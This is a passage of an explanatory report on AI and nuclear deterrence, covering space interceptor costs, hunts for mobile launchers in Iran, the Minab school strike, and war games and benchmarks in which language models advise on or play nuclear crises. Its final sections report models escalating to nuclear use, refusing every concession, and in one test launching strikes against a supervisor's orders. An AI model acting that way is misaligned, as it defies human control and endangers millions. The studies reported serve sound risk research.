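| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures assume interceptors that reach 4 kilometres a second, never fail and face no countermeasures. They also assume a defence that doesn't cover Alaska and some northern American cities. The numbers rise in proportion to the size of the attack only when the missiles are launched from the same area within about 200 seconds of each other. After that, other interceptors have moved into position.

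AI could shorten the delay before an interceptor fires. The American Physical Society allows 45 seconds for a solid-fuelled missile, 30 to detect it and 15 to work out its path. That leaves 120 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18. Stein and colleagues also consider a 15-second delay, which would require better sensors and leave no time for a human decision. By a rough calculation that ignores the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, this would give the interceptor 150 seconds and reduce the number needed by about a third. But the enemy can also reduce the time available by building missiles that burn out sooner. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, estimated in 1990 that a missile could burn for only 100 seconds if it were about 5 per cent heavier. Against that missile, a system with a 15-second delay would have only 85 seconds, and would need about twice as many interceptors as a system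 with a 45-second delay needs against a Hwasong-18.

An enemy could also attack the interceptors. A 1990 study by an American nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that an undefended interceptor in orbit would cost about 40 times as much as destroying it with small ground-launched weapons. Stein and colleagues think the anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have since tested cost much more than the weapons in that study. Cheap unarmed rockets could draw fire from an automatic system, leaving fewer interceptors for the real attack.

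### The price of one more missile

The cost of stopping one more missile from orbit includes all the extra interceptors it makes necessary, whereas Pimpale's illustration compares the price of one interceptor with that of one missile. If each Hwasong-18 added to a salvo requires another 1,600 interceptors, then even at $100,000 each the defender must spend $160 million to counter it. That is 160 times the $1 million price of Pimpale's illustrative missile, and eight times the $20 million that the American Physical Society uses as a more realistic price. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the cost to $360 million. Against slow-burning Hwasong-15s, it would be only $40 million per missile, or twice the $20 million price.

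An interceptor would have to cost no more than $12,500, including its launch, to break even against a $20 million Hwasong-18. The American Physical Society assumes that each interceptor and its supporting equipment together weigh about 600 kilograms. Launching that much would cost $300,000 at $500 per kilogram, a price SpaceX's Starship rocket might achieve. Even a 40-kilogram interceptor, the lightest in the proposals that Stein and colleagues review, would cost $20,000 to launch at that price.

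However, Pimpale's case is stronger than this comparison suggests, because he would use missile defence only against the weapons that survived a first strike. If a strike could destroy 95 per cent of a country's missiles, the country would have to build 20 more for one of them to survive. At $20 million each, that is $400 million, more than the attacker's $160 million. An attacker with both cheap interceptors and an effective first strike could therefore defeat a rival that it could not defeat with either alone.

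The rival would then put its money into the forces most likely to survive, such as submarines. A submarine fires all its missiles from one place, which is the hardest case for interceptors in orbit. Stopping 16 missiles that burned as fast as a Hwasong-18 would take 25,600 interceptors, or 57,600 allowing time for a decision. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would be enough if they all worked and their orbits reached far enough north. The orbits in the American Physical Society's calculation would not even cover Russia's current land-based launch sites.

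### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the US missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would include interceptors in space. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on costs, estimated that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and that the space interceptors would account for 60 per cent of the total.

TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, at an average of $22 million each, and could engage ten missiles at once. Keeping that number in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites. Launches account for less than 5 per cent of the cost, so cheaper rockets would reduce it only slightly. The CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have. Stein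 and colleagues suspect that the CBO assumed a delay of only about 15 seconds before firing, which would help explain why its estimate of the interceptors needed is lower than the American Physical Society's.

The whole space layer would cost $743 billion and stop ten missiles. If AI made it ten times cheaper, the United States could stop ten missiles for about $74 billion, which it could easily afford, or a hundred for the original price. But China's northern fields alone have more than three hundred silos, so falling costs would threaten North Korea's deterrent long before China's or Russia's.

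The official estimate is about $185 billion through 2035, much lower than the CBO's. According to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told lawmakers that outside groups base their figures on the cost of older systems. Stein and colleagues put the SM-3 Block IIA, an older interceptor launched from ships, at $27 million to $30 million. They base their own estimates on a price of $1.3 million for each interceptor in space, which they describe as unlikely to be achieved.

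Guetlein's plans are now more modest than the president's order. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* describes a first stage that would connect mostly existing equipment to deter a small attack by a state such as North Korea, or a surprise strike on American leaders. Newer technology would follow by 2035. According to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, Guetlein has said that he will not go ahead with interceptors in space if they prove unaffordable. The Pentagon has dropped several companies from parts of the competition to develop them, including SpaceX and Firefly, one of the two companies whose accounts Pimpale used. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* reports that Senate appropriators cut the programme's 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4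 billion. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January doubt that the programme is needed. These developments do not show what AI-designed interceptors might cost in 2035.

### Weapons that avoid missile defence

A state that expected its missiles to fail could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. The American Physical Society lists short-range missiles fired from ships near the American coast, cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater vehicles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would explode off a coastal city, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with theoretically unlimited range.

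Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible threat. Nobody has confirmed that it works, it can threaten only coasts, and a first strike should destroy most of the submarines that carry it. He adds that the sensors an attacker built to find missile submarines could find the torpedoes too. But Russia could leave Poseidons on the seabed in advance, so that they would not depend on submarines surviving. They would still need to receive an order to attack, and radio waves travel poorly through seawater.

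*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* extends the list to stealth bombers and to bombs smuggled into the enemy's country before a war, an idea Fearon also raises. However cheap interceptors become, they can't stop a bomb that is already in place. But hiding one abroad is very risky for its owner. It deters nobody unless the enemy knows or suspects it is there, and an enemy who suspects it will search. If the enemy found one, that could start the war the owner wanted to prevent. The owner would also have to leave nuclear weapons for years in places it did not control, where a terrorist group might steal one.

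## What past and recent wars show about hunting hidden weapons

In the late 1960s, many specialists expected missile submarines to stay hidden for decades, as many do today, yet the US Navy was routinely following Soviet ones. Long and Green (2014), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, use declassified histories and officials' recollections to argue that the United States was far better at finding Soviet nuclear weapons than most outside experts realised.

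### Soviet submarines and mobile missiles

Early Soviet submarine missiles had such a short range that the boats had to sail far into the Atlantic to threaten American cities, passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. At a certain depth, seawater bends sound back towards that depth from above and below, so noise in this channel can travel hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave only a rough position, so an American attack submarine then moved in and followed the Soviet boat, sometimes for its whole patrol. If the submarine lost contact, aircraft helped to find the boat again. American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times in 1970 alone.

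In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. Sound travels less far in those shallow seas than in deep water. The Americans responded by towing long lines of microphones behind ships, laying sensors at short notice, and tracking submarines as they left port. They reportedly also tapped undersea cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed the timing and tactics of Soviet patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled knowing exactly which Soviet submarines were in port and having attack submarines trailing those at sea. He felt he could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

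Nobody ever tested Jeremiah's confidence, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. The Soviet Union, which had a spy ring inside the US Navy, knew about the threat and, judging by its behaviour, took it seriously. But for some years its ability to retaliate was weaker than most analysts, and perhaps its own leaders, believed. The Americans achieved this with favourable geography, better microphones and espionage, long before modern AI.

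The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. In 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack such weapons. It was required to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them, so even a strike that met the higher figure could have left a quarter of the force. An SS-25 travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which might use the radio. If a crew reported reaching a coded location, American listeners could learn over time which launch site the code meant. The United States also began work on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it entered service. How well any of this worked is still secret. Censors have blacked out the two pages on the subject in an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

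### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had mobile launchers for Scud missiles that could reach Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against them but could not confirm that it had destroyed any. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* counts about 69,000 sorties in the hunt for Germany's V-weapons in the Second World War, yet the Germans still began firing them a week after D-Day.

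Sceptics of counterforce often cite the Scud hunt. Long and Green think it is a poor guide to a nuclear strike, for several reasons:

- The Americans had not mapped Iraq's launch sites and hiding places before the war.
- Iraqi crews received their orders by landline or courier, so there was little radio traffic to intercept.
- The hunters used aircraft with conventional bombs, which have to be much more precise than nuclear missiles.
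- A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25 and is easier to move and hide.
- Pilots took few risks, because the Scuds carried inaccurate conventional warheads.

The lack of preparation is probably the most important of these, because Israel later prepared for years to hunt Iranian launchers and did far better. Iraq's radio silence also supports the opposing argument, because it showed that a force using landlines and couriers is very hard to find, and a nuclear state could do the same. Long and Green reply that orders would then reach the crews slowly, and that governments have been reluctant to let isolated crews decide when to launch.

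### Iranian launchers in June 2025

According to the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann (2026), Israel's twelve-day war against Iran in 2025 was arguably the first in which an air campaign destroyed mobile launchers in large numbers. His *Race to the Bottom*, about the larger war that followed, credits the successes in that war mainly to intelligence gathered beforehand and drones overhead. Both were already important in 2025. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes years of Israeli spying on Iran's armed forces and the smuggling of attack drones into the country.

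Israeli jets first struck Iran's air defences and killed many of its commanders. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports that armed drones then stayed over the relevant parts of Iran throughout the war and hit some launchers shortly before they fired. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), citing an Israeli defence ministry assessment, reported that drones flew 60 per cent of the Israeli air force's flight hours.

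The best available figures come from the Israeli military, which had an interest in the result. It estimated that Iran had 350 launchers before the war and about 100 afterwards, a loss of 71 per cent. According to the Jerusalem Post, some senior Israeli military sources put the loss at only about half. Whichever estimate is right, Iran's missile fire fell steeply. Cicurel (2025), in *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*, counts about 200 missiles on the first night and fewer than 30 on each of the last five days. He explains that every launch revealed the launcher's position to the aircraft and drones watching overhead.

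Iran adapted as its force shrank. It fired smaller salvos over more hours of the day, used more advanced missiles and launched from further east. Israel had been intercepting at least 90 per cent of the missiles that threatened populated areas, but after 18 June it intercepted only 83 per cent. On 22 June ten missiles got through, the most in any attack of the war, even though Iran had lost many of its launchers.

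### Iranian launchers in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 missile launchers at the start. After one week, the Israeli military believed 100 to 200 were still operational, Shoval (2026) reported in *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out*. Five days later, the military's chief of staff said about two-thirds were gone, according to Vilches Arguello (2026) in *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*. By then, a week of intensive bombing had left the total largely unchanged, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in the Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026).

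The launchers that were easiest to find were presumably destroyed first. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes how crews hid the surviving launchers in barns and thickets and under bridges, and had only minutes to escape drones and satellites when they drove out to fire. Iran also kept launchers in tunnel complexes that it called missile cities. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that drones watched the entrances to about a dozen of these complexes, so launchers that Iran had made mobile for safety became predictable.

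In early April, US intelligence thought that roughly half of Iran's missile launchers were intact, while Israeli officials said that only 20 to 25 per cent were operational. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, attributes much of the gap to launchers trapped underground, which Israel did not count and the American figure may have included. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "completely wrong".

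Iran dug out about 100 trapped launchers in the days after a ceasefire in early April, which brought its total to about 280, or around 60 per cent of the pre-war number, according to Business Standard's *Iran's missile, drone arsenal rebound despite US, Israeli strikes*. By May US intelligence put the figure at about 70 per cent, an assessment the White House also rejected. According to i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile*, one reason for the recovery is that American planners often settled for blocking tunnel entrances, because they were short of bombs that could destroy deep tunnels and wanted to save some for a possible war in Asia.

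Iran's rate of fire is a poor guide to how many launchers it has left. The United Arab Emirates reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days of the war and only 24 in the next three. Hoffmann attributed the drop mainly to the loss of launchers, but American officials later thought Iran was also holding launchers back for a long war. Prothom Alo's *মার্কিন হামলায় ক্ষতিগ্রস্ত বাংকার দ্রুত সারিয়ে ক্ষেপণাস্ত্র ছুড়ছে ইরান*, a Bengali account of the American intelligence, adds that decoys left the United States unsure how many real launchers it had hit. Iran was still firing about 20 missiles a day after five weeks. In June, two months after the ceasefire, Kuwait said it had intercepted 30 ballistic missiles, according to AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*.

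In November, after the United States and Israel had been watching and bombing Iran for months, American estimates of its remaining missiles still ranged from 1,500 to 2,500. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. A government planning a disarming first strike would need a much better count before attacking.

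### Maven and the school in Minab

The best-documented use of AI in the 2026 war is the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also picked the unit best placed to hit each target and suggested routes and weapons. Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

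*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. In earlier wars, staff took hours to draw up and check a list of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of this work to minutes. The time saved matters most against moving launchers. But the number of targets struck is weak evidence of what share of hidden weapons the attackers found, because headquarters, runways and factories can stay on a target list for years. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory.

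One of the first day's targets was a primary school in the southern city of Minab, where two American Tomahawk missiles killed about 120 children. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as one. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

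Accounts of the cause differ. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence. They also cited the rushed timetable and cuts to the teams that protect civilians, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

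These accounts can be reconciled. The record was wrong before Maven used it, and people working quickly seem to have assumed that the software would catch the mistake. Researchers have also studied this kind of over-reliance in experiments. AI may also be able to reduce such errors. Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks old intelligence, and it has already found some anomalies.

In military terms, the strike on Minab wasted two missiles. In a disarming first strike, leaving a real weapon off the target list would be more dangerous for the attacker than hitting a wrong target. Old images, unconnected databases and haste could cause that omission too, and the attacker might learn of it only when the weapon was launched.

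### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Its security service had spent 18 months planning the operation, known as Spider Web. It hid small attack drones in cargo trucks and launched them at air bases inside Russia. CSIS counts about 40 aircraft hit, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers that Russia will struggle to replace. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. CSIS also cites experts who think Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers, a share that is high partly because so few of them were fit to fly.

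The attack gives the balance view some support because it shows that a state can lose part of its nuclear force to cheap conventional weapons. But parked bombers are the easiest nuclear forces to find and damage, and the drones did not hit Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines. Russia could still have destroyed Ukraine, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons. An attacker may therefore be able to wear down a nuclear force gradually, as long as the owner remains confident in the rest after each loss.

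Spider Web supports the spread view in that it shows how cheap the weapons can now be. But the rest of the operation took a wartime government's intelligence service a year and a half, and a small group would have trouble repeating it, even with expert advice from an AI. A group that only wanted to burn a few aircraft would need much less. According to CSIS, American bombers are also badly protected against such attacks.

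### What would carry over to a nuclear strike

Faster ways of finding hidden weapons would also help in hunting nuclear ones. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, predicted that the decisive advance would come from combining many sources, such as drone video, hacked computers, phone tracking and informers, with AI to direct the search and identify targets. During the Cold War, satellites passed overhead only occasionally, and reports from agents were rare. Israel's success in 2025 fits his prediction fairly well, though the published accounts credit spies and drones more than AI.

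The hunters' control of the air would be much harder to reproduce. Israel claimed "full aerial superiority" over Iran after only a few days of the June 2025 war (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025). Drones could then circle for hours above likely hiding places. CSIS doubts that the United States could count on this in a war with China. It modelled a strike in the 2030s and found that China would have at most 22 mobile launchers left even if its forces were on high alert, but that result depends on assumed detection rates, not on wartime experience. Long and Green suggest that stealthy drones could slip into western China around the strongest defences. A few might get through, but Israel and the United States had large numbers of drones overhead.

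Israel also had twelve days. Cutting Iran's launchers from 350 to 100 in that time means destroying about 10 per cent of the remaining launchers each day. At that pace, Israel would have destroyed fewer than one in the half-hour a long-range nuclear missile takes to arrive, and Iran would have had days to fire the rest. Nuclear warheads would destroy launchers faster, but many Iranian launchers were exposed when they fired or drove out to fire. Against a nuclear force, finding a launcher when it fires would be too late.

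The greatest difference is how many surviving weapons an attacker can tolerate. By Cicurel's count, Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025, and 57 hit populated areas. FDD puts the number of civilians killed at 28. Israel could reasonably call its campaign a success, but if those 57 missiles had carried nuclear warheads, they would have destroyed its cities several times over.

A nuclear state would also probably behave differently from Iran before fighting started. Bracken writes that no country has ever sent all its mobile missiles out of their bases at once. Doing so in a crisis would make them harder to find, but it could also alarm a rival that knew where the launchers were and expected to lose track of them within a day.

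## War games and experiments on crisis decisions

A rival with only minutes to decide could mistake the dispersal of missile launchers for preparation to attack. AI could make such mistakes more likely even if every arsenal could still survive a first strike. The evidence on this danger comes from war games and experiments, some with human players and some with AI models.

### Less time to decide

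Software such as Maven lets armed forces choose targets in minutes instead of hours. The political scientist Michael Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how this speed could affect nuclear decisions. A country that expected to lose a conventional war very quickly, or to lose its leaders in the first hours, might adopt launch on warning. It might also give officers or machines advance authority to fire. The Soviet Union developed such a system, called Perimeter. Accounts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service, but according to most, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

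Both measures make false alarms more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five long-range missiles, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, because a small one would bring retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet nuclear forces. Nobody knows whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion. It would have had to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones.

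How far an officer should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every thousand days. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, 99.9 per cent of its alarms will be false. In a crisis that raises the daily chance to one in a hundred, about 91 per cent will be genuine. Leaders who overestimate the chance of an attack, perhaps because they fear a rival's AI, will therefore trust an alarm too much.

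AI could also give leaders more time. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten minutes. If the alert takes four minutes to reach the leaders, they have six left. Software that halved the delay would give them two more minutes, which they could use to check the alarm against another sensor. But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots.

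Horowitz expects states to take the greatest risks with AI when they doubt their ability to retaliate. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would then find automation more tempting than the United States would.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly committed to human control. There is no public evidence that any state lets an AI model decide whether to launch.

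These promises remain vague. Kimball (2026) wrote in September, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that there were still no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold states accountable, and that nuclear states had not held sustained talks on how to apply the principle. Most of the promises also cover only the decision, not the information behind it. If an officer in Petrov's position believed a false alarm from an AI and a president then ordered retaliation, a human would still have made every decision. The wording of the 2022 American policy goes further, requiring human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President".

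### Games and experiments with people

War games let researchers watch people make decisions that nobody has had to make in reality. Proud Prophet, an American game in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). But a single game cannot show whether another group of players would have done the same.

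In 2018, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution devised a game about a fast-moving nuclear conflict (*Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Reader Supported News). She and her colleagues had 580 people play it in 115 sessions and published the results in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether a team learned of a cyber weakness in its own nuclear command network and whether it could exploit one in its opponent's.

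Players who feared for their own network were not immediately inclined to use nuclear weapons first. But they were more inclined to delegate or automate launch authority, as the argument about decision time predicts. Schneider and her colleagues worried more about the teams that could attack the other side's network, because confidence in the cyber weapon encouraged those teams to attack the opponent's nuclear forces more aggressively. The game was about cyber weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about AI, but a leader whose AI can supposedly find every launcher might be overconfident in the same way.

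A government might also automate retaliation to make its threats more believable. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in 2025 with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), nuclear threats backed by automated systems could seem more credible because they left less room for a human to back down. The experiment shows why a leader might want such a system, but not how a government would react to a real one.

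Other experiments test whether people can tell when to ignore a machine. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for a 2024 study of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice that might be wrong, were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were especially prone to trust it too much, while those with more knowledge and experience were less so.

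In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the comparison group. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may help officers judge when to trust AI.

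Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than guessing and so had more reason to take advice. The civilians also answered in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people, while the cadets answered in 2025.

Ignoring a machine can be as disastrous as trusting it. In 1988 the computer system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing 290 people. Making the software more accurate does not solve the problem, because people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators might therefore find it hardest to doubt a mistaken early-warning system if it had worked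 perfectly for the previous twenty years.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed some escalation at first, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear use was rare. It also describes a 2025 test of 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

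Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides stated what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

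At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Most of the nuclear use was tactical, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. The models threatened attacks on the enemy's homeland in 76 per cent of games, but only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

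Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it always used them and won 75 per cent of the time. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes just before the game was due to end. Payne thinks that training had led the model to avoid escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this tendency.

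The deadline also meant that the model had little to lose by starting a nuclear war on the last turn, because it would not have to govern the country afterwards. A real leader facing defeat would still have to live with the consequences.

The rules rewarded escalation in other ways too. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that used nuclear weapons against an opponent using only conventional forces gained a further advantage. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate slightly further than it predicted its opponent would.

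In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that the design of a war game may affect escalation more than the choice of AI model. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had AI models play out a border crisis between two nuclear states. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say whether the freedom to set goals or the freedom to invent moves made the earlier games calmer. They estimate that a few hundred runs with one model could answer this.

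*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes this behavior to the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written far more about making threats than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The texts presumably also include many stories in which computers start nuclear wars. Panda and Reddie add that games between models can show how models behave, but not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

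### One model in three tests

Two later studies, both published in August 2026, tested GPT-5.2 along with other models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise on the last move of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times in each of three situations and four languages.

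In a broader study, Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, each model had to recommend either no forceful action, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | Decision | Nuclear use |
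|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Repeated moves against a nuclear-armed opponent | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Repeated moves against a nuclear-armed opponent | Every game |
| Touchent | One final move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The length of the games explains part of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. For 95 per cent of games to include one, the chance would have to be about 9 per cent per decision. The 95 per cent figure is a share of games rather than decisions, although AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats the popular summary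 that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

The scenarios probably explain most of the remaining difference. Touchent's game removed deterrence, and five of the nine models launched in most of their runs, whatever the situation or language. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios did not offer victory as a reward. All eight of their models almost always avoided nuclear use but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of crisis answers. An adviser that readily suggests threats could still make a crisis worse, especially since opponents in Payne's games backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

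Small changes in wording can matter as much as the situation. In Touchent's runs where a launch was unnecessary because the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test, telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese lowered it to 37 per cent. The Japanese answers often mentioned moral costs that the instructions had left out. French and Portuguese had mixed effects, and models that almost always launched in English also almost always launched in Japanese.

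In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. This difference may partly reflect real policies, since some states openly threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

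### Whether AI advice could slow a crisis down

Leo Keay argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that AI could also help leaders see where a crisis might lead. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, and had it work through possible wars hundreds of times, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when a side was about to lose the regional war, before its survival as a state was in danger, and their use tended to stay limited. Stalemates were more common than clear victories. Keay argues that exploring many such paths could show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control and where they could still contain it.

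A leader might well become more cautious after learning that nuclear use rarely brings victory, but might become less cautious after learning that it usually stays limited. In his article, Keay does not report how often either outcome occurred. His exercises with human players also suggested that nuclear use is most likely when conventional defeat is impending, which gives that finding more support than the model alone could. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects to any use of such open-ended games to guide policy without an auditable case that they are safe. A model can determine both what a country attempts and what happens as a result, so a bias towards escalation could enter twice. Running the game more often would not remove that bias.

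Current models also give inconsistent advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs but not in others, which a president who asked only once would not know. Consistency alone would not be enough, because Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

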